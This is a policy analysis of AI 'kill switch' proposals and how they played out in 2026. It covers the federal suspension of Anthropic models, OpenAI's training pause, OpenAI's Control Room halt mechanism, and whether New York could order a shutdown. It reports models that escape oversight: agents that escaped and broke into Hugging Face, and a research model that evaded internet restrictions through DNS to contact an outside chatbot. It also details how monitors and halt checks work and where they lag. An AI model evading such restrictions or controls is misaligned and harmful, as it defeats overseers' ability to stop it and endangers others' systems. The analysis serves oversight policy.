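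It is legally unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the technology must be "released" to the person, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mismatch between rules written for transfers of an identifiable item and a service that anyone can call at any time.

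Commerce could reply that access does give the technology away, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares a model's answers to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

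The shutdown was less complete than it looked to customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The letter did not require the company to delete any weights, and it did not bar American employees from using the two models. On June 26 the department let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

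Anthropic got the models back by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it has also increased false alarms during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The shutdown probably did not make anyone much safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat the test on commercially available models. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the block was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A switch that stops one company's model works best when that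 model can do something others cannot, or when the model itself is the attacker.

The government still showed that it could take a model off the market in an evening without a kill switch law. Any company that sells access to a model can refuse it, so Anthropic did not have to install anything. Sobhan (2026) also reports, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. New York has no export controls of its own to use this way.

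### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

OpenAI's shutdown was voluntary and affected a different part of the business. Over the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, it had already stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one at a time after checking them. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

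On September 20, the day before Hochul's news conference, another research model bypassed its internet restrictions during training. It was supposedly cut off from the internet, but it exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used DNS requests to contact an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

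OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company thought it needed better protection against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI restarted training on October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the research environments as having no live internet access.

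No government ordered the pause, and OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough to end it. This arrangement works only if the company wants to stop.

On November 9 OpenAI announced a permanent halt system for its research computers, which it calls Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an ID number from Control Room. Any job in which a model works as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough.
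2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorizes the job.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system cancels the authorization, and the engine refuses all further requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine rather than in the code for individual jobs because researchers constantly change that code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of a canceled job may keep running, but it can no longer get anything from the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent authorizations so the engine doesn't have to check every request anew. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

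If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request. At launch this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. Its public products have separate controls for taking a model down.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, and in practice that decision takes longer. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted in August, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. The process could take an hour, almost all of it before anyone uses the switch. In late September OpenAI recommended that developers pause a dangerous run automatically while alerting an employee, according to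 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even an hour would probably have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what the attack looked like. CIOL reports that the company has released no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm.

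### A New York order against a model hosted elsewhere

Suppose New York had given DIGIT the power to order a shutdown. (Whether a state may lawfully do that is a separate question.) A California company runs its model on servers in Virginia. A customer in Texas starts an agent that uses the model, and the agent breaks into a Buffalo hospital's network. DIGIT could order the company to block users in New York, or to stop the model for everyone.

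| Target | Order to block New York users | Order to stop the model for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers with accounts at the developer | Mostly blocked | Blocked |
| New Yorkers using other companies' products built on the model | Blocked only if the developer can tell where they are | Blocked |
| The Texas customer's agent | Keeps running | Stops at its next request to the model |
| Programs that the agent has left on the hospital's computers | Keep running | Keep running |
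| The developer's training and testing | Continues | Continues unless the order covers it |
| Published or stolen copies of the weights | Keep running | Keep running |

Blocking the model in New York would not help the hospital, because the attacker's account is in Texas. It could even harm the hospital if its security staff were using the same model to find the intruder.

The order might also affect users outside New York. In June Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so it shut out both. Location is easier to check than nationality, since a company can look at billing and internet addresses, but people can route their traffic through another state. Reddie also notes that other firms build products on frontier models. The model's developer may see only the firm's requests and be unable to tell which ones came from New York. A company facing a large fine for every user it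 missed might prefer to turn the model off completely.

Stopping the model for everyone would halt the attack but would also cut off customers in the other 49 states and abroad. The hospital would still have to disconnect the infected machines and cancel any passwords the agent had stolen. It could do that without an order, and probably sooner than DIGIT could write one. If the agent ran on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, an order to Moonshot would not stop it, and officials would need to find whoever owned or rented out the computers.

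A state order could also come too late. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face a little over 30 hours after their escape, less than half the time that the RAISE Act allows for reporting an incident. Requiring companies to stop their own dangerous jobs would avoid the delay of waiting for the state to act. A state order would be more useful against a company that refused to act, or in an emergency that lasted for days.

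### The cost of cutting off a service

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Even so, the June shutdown was probably a mild test of how much harm an interruption can do. The models had been out for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on them, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models.

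Shutting down a model that people have used for a year would be much more disruptive. Mondaq warns that companies outside the United States could lose AI tools critical to their work. A hospital might have rebuilt its record-keeping around the model, or a bank might have rebuilt its fraud checks, and the staff who knew the old procedures may have left by then. Few of those customers would have been involved in the incident that led to the shutdown.

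A shutdown can also take a model away from people who use it for defense. The partners who had Mythos 5 were using it for cybersecurity, and they lost access for two weeks. If attackers can get similar help from another model during a shutdown, everyone is slightly less safe. This is less of a concern when the model itself is out of control.

Having another model ready would reduce the damage from a shutdown. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic already sends it to Opus 4.8. A company could redirect all of a halted model's traffic in the same way, which is close to one of the graduated measures in the House bill. This would help only if the older model did not have the same fault and customers' software worked with it. Regular drills would show whether the software worked, and would also test the kill switch.

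The switch can cause an outage. OpenAI can design Control Room to block everything if Control Room fails, because an unnecessary stop in research mostly just delays the company's work. If a public service used the same design, a software bug or an attack on the switch could take down a hospital's systems. A public switch that let requests through when it failed would avoid this, but it might not work in the emergency it was built for.

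These differences are a good reason to require different levels of evidence for pausing research and for shutting down public services. OpenAI already pauses research when its staff cannot explain a serious alert within half an hour, and New York could reasonably require every large developer to do the same. An alert that stays unexplained for half an hour would be a poor reason to cut off a model that hospitals use, unless the model was already attacking someone or the developer had a tested replacement ready.

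## How the White House, industry and commentators responded

By the evening of Hochul's news conference, a White House official had told Newsday by email that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". A spokesperson for Hochul told the newspaper that the governor "will use every tool at her disposal to keep New Yorkers safe".

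The official was objecting to state AI laws in general, and the quoted passage does not mention a kill switch. The administration had itself forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it can hardly object to the idea of switching off a model.

The official's two complaints are in tension. If state laws conflict, a company cannot follow one set of rules everywhere. If the strictest state sets national policy, a company can follow that state's rules everywhere, but people in other states had no say in them.

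The second complaint fits the existing laws better. New York gives companies less time than California does to report incidents, and The Paypers notes that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 adds independent audits. A company can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest requirement on each point. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the combined result as a "de facto national standard" for reporting by the most advanced developers.

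Shutdown requirements would conflict only if states demanded incompatible designs. For example, one state might require a public service to shut down when the switch itself fails, while another might require it to keep running. New York could avoid such a conflict by copying California's wording, as it did with SB 53. A state that ordered a model stopped everywhere would much more clearly be deciding for the other states.

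President Trump's own objection, made before Hochul spoke, is broader. He dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). A New York rule could burden American companies more than Chinese ones if it kept the RAISE Act's revenue test, which tends to spare Chinese developers. But a kill switch would slow companies down very little unless it led to frequent or mistaken shutdowns, and that risk is mainly an argument for strictly limiting when a shutdown can be triggered.

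### The executive order behind the reply

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several agencies a part in limiting those laws:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
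- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

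Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January through an internal memo, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate, newer task force from November that coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

The order does not cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with the federal rules on airline fares and car emissions, where Congress itself displaced state regulation. The task force has to persuade a court instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), writing that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state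 AI laws. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, has contested each of the administration's attempts to override those laws.

A kill switch would probably provoke the White House more than the AI measures Hochul has already taken. In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but spare those on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. Hochul's chatbot law, toy ban and data center moratorium fall largely within those exceptions. A shutdown rule for frontier models would fall outside them, unless the advisers used a clause that lets them exempt other topics.

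The Justice Department has so far supported lawsuits against laws quite different from a shutdown rule. In April xAI sued Colorado over an act requiring AI developers and users to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. The department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the act itself authorized discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument does not obviously apply to a shutdown rule. In August the department supported another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

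Colorado replaced its act in May, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but the outcome suggests that the administration can weaken a state law without winning a case. As of early December, the administration did not appear to have sued New York over the RAISE Act.

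### Whether a state shutdown rule could survive in court

A rule requiring companies to have a working kill switch would be much easier to defend than a power to order a model shut down everywhere.

Federal law preempts state law that conflicts with it, but Congress does not appear to have passed a law on shutting down frontier models. The task force could also rely on existing federal regulations. In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory is a poor fit for a kill switch, because it concerns the truthfulness of a model's answers and a model that is off gives none.

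A New York order could more plausibly conflict with a specific federal decision. If federal officials had just cleared a model for release and DIGIT then ordered it shut off, the company could argue that the state was overriding that clearance. But the federal review is formally voluntary, and a clearance that a company does not legally need is a weak basis for setting aside a state's emergency powers.

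Congress could settle whether states may require an AI kill switch. A bipartisan House draft from June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban would very likely have covered a shutdown requirement that applied during training.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states can do to that trade on their own. In his order, Trump claimed that some state AI laws regulate beyond state borders. xAI made the same complaint in Colorado, arguing that the act covered any system affecting a single resident, wherever the company built or ran it. It also argued that, under the balancing test courts use, the act's burdens on interstate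 trade were excessive relative to its local benefits.

The Supreme Court weakened the first argument in 2023. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The justices held that a state law's effects outside the state are not enough, on their own, to strike it down. By similar reasoning, New York could probably require every frontier model sold in the state to have a tested shutdown mechanism. The burden would be modest, because companies that sell access to a model can already deny that access.

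A shutdown order with nationwide effect has a weaker legal basis. California controlled only what people could sell in California. In the Buffalo hospital example, New York would be stopping a customer in Texas from using a server in Virginia. New York's best argument is that the injury took place in Buffalo, and that states can act against outsiders who harm their residents. A judge might accept this during an attack on a New York hospital, but not when officials only feared that a model could escape control.

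xAI argued on free speech grounds that Colorado was forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people, and that the act's disclosure duties compelled it to speak. The disclosure argument threatens the RAISE Act's published safety frameworks more than it threatens a kill switch. A shutdown rule does not tell a company what its model should say, but it does silence the model, and users could claim a right to receive the answers.

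A New York shutdown power would be legally safer with a limit like the one California's agency recommended in November, which would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that works. In Arcara v. Cloud Books, a 1986 case from near Buffalo, a district attorney wanted to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The U.S. Supreme Court found no free speech violation because the law targeted prostitution, not books. New York's highest court then ruled against the closure under the state constitution, which it read as requiring a measure no broader than necessary.

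Companies could also challenge a shutdown law if its trigger were vague. Business groups called Hochul's October chatbot law unconstitutionally vague and too broad, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026). A shutdown law triggered by "loss of control" would draw the same objection unless it listed specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

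Hochul may weigh these arguments well before a judge does, as she did when she vetoed the accuracy-warning bill in November. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had warned her that the bill might be unconstitutional, according to WXXI News. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on it.

### The states' broader answer

State officials argue that they have to act because Washington has not, and they mostly do not defend a patchwork of state laws as the ideal. Hochul said on September 9 that states could not solve the problem alone. Governors concede that the federal government can do more against AI threats than they can, according to the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota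 Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

This only partly answers the White House. A gap in federal regulation is a good reason for a state to require safety plans or a working kill switch, but it does not give New York authority over a customer in Texas.

On November 17, Attorney General James created an AI unit to lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, which is already law, and to develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring. The unit could plausibly work on the legal side of a kill switch, though James is not known to have asked it to.

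### The companies' silence, and what they said elsewhere

There is no known public response to Hochul's remark from any AI company, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, or from the trade groups Tech:NYC, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Hochul had given them no bill or order to oppose, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think.

The closest industry criticism was of Newsom and his executive order rather than Hochul's proposal. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, said that Newsom was mostly trying to show he was "jumping on the issue of the moment" and that the order "doesn't really do very much" beyond asking experts to explore the question, according to KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026).

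Eight weeks later, Newsom's agency recommended a shutdown requirement and an emergency power for the state, which is a fairly good reply to Kovacevich's criticism. That criticism would have applied better to Hochul, who had not assigned the question to anyone.

The largest laboratories had less reason to complain about California. Newsom's interest in a kill switch matched what they were already working toward, according to *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the two laws on independent verification that his order speeds up, OpenAI after changing its position that month. Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI wanted a narrower version.

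Endorsing outside auditors is very different from accepting a state official who can turn off a product. Anthropic protested in June when the federal government did roughly that. In October, however, the federal government promised to let states keep a role in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. The companies would probably tolerate a requirement to maintain a kill switch but fight any law that let the state use it.

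The trade groups' 2025 positions concern the original RAISE bill and do not mention a kill switch. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Leading the Future, the political fund that advertised against the bill, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, told WSKG (2025) that California's law was workable and New York should copy it. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the closer match with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

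Samuels's argument could now support a kill switch. If California adopts a shutdown requirement and New York copies it, Tech:NYC could no longer object that the two states' rules differ. That objection would be stronger if New York acted first or went further.

### Did Hochul change her mind?

The sharpest known commentary on Hochul's announcement came from Hell Gate, where Edwards called it a "significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act less than a year before. Hochul's changes did remove the only provisions that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. But Edwards understates the remaining requirements by writing that companies now only have to include a warning in their safety plans. Companies must also follow those plans and report serious incidents.

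The same article's summary points to another explanation, that the kill switch idea "follows California's lead". Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act had also followed California.

Hochul could also say that the facts changed, though a new danger would not explain why the earlier bill's safeguards were unnecessary. When she negotiated the chapter amendment, nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents break into another company. She came close to this argument on September 21, when she said AI was becoming harder to predict, according to World Journal.

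In a November interview with WAMC, WNYC reporter Jon Campbell described Hochul's turn from AI champion to skeptic during her reelection campaign. He linked the change to public opinion and whistleblowers but did not mention the kill switch. He said technology companies were "kind of okay" with her data center moratorium but "really, really hate" the stricter one that lawmakers passed.

The campaign does not fully explain Hochul's interest in AI, because she stayed interested after the election in early November. Within three weeks she opened the AI research center, banned AI toys and promised more proposals for January. The kill switch itself fits Campbell's account better, because Hochul is not known to have mentioned it again after the campaign. She gave up nothing by raising it, and unlike the moratorium, it did not stop anyone from building.

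### Safety and civil liberties objections

Safety organizations do not appear to have responded to Hochul's proposal either. Their comments on related proposals suggest that many would start with outside checks on the companies. Ben Snyder of Encode AI singled out the independent examiners in RAISE Act 2.0. In Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of Newsom's advisers, said that who verifies a laboratory's safety claims and how to shut AI down reliably are among the hardest questions in the field.

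There is a good case for putting the examiners first. Nobody will use a kill switch during an attack they haven't noticed, and a company's assurance that its switch works is worth little until someone else has tested it. But a switch can stop a dangerous model that the examiners missed. The two measures hardly compete for money or attention, since the same law could require a switch and have an examiner test it.

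The civil liberties objection applies mainly to a switch that the government controls. Officials could use it against a model whose answers they dislike, or threaten to do so to get their way. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI raised a similar fear about a president hostile to one AI company. Strict limits on when the switch can be used, along with quick court review, would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a company might give in before reaching a judge. Leaving the switch with the company would be safer in this respect, but it would require trusting the company to use it.

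### What New Yorkers think

No known poll has asked New Yorkers about a kill switch, and the available state polling on AI is mostly about data centers. The interviews for Siena Research Institute's *The Siena Poll* (2026) ended on September 17, four days before Hochul's news conference, so the results cannot reflect voters' reactions to it.

In that poll, 63 percent of likely voters opposed new large data centers in their part of the state once the moratorium ends, and 25 percent supported them. Opposition was 75 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among independents, according to WAMC's *New Yorkers sound off on Gov race, data centers* (2026). Republicans supported the data centers by 43 to 41 percent.

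Fox 5 New York's *Latest polling numbers for NY governor between Hochul, Blakeman* reported that opposition had risen from 52 percent in a month. Part of that rise may not be real, because the two figures may have come from different questions. According to WAMC, the August question asked whether the moratorium was the right policy.

Hostility to data centers is a poor guide to opinion on a kill switch, because people can oppose a data center over noise or electricity prices and have no view on rogue AI agents. But the Siena results show that Hochul took little political risk by sounding tough on the industry.

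Kovacevich told KALW that AI was still not among voters' top 10 concerns. This is consistent with June polling in New York, where 77 percent of voters ranked affordability as one of their top two issues, according to WXXI News' *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026). But voters can want AI regulated even if they care more about affordability. In a national survey of 1,002 registered voters in May, 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

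The same survey, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), is less encouraging for a state kill switch. Only 39 percent of respondents thought state governments should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51 percent for the federal government and 54 percent for the technology industry. They answered two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and their trust in the industry may have fallen since.
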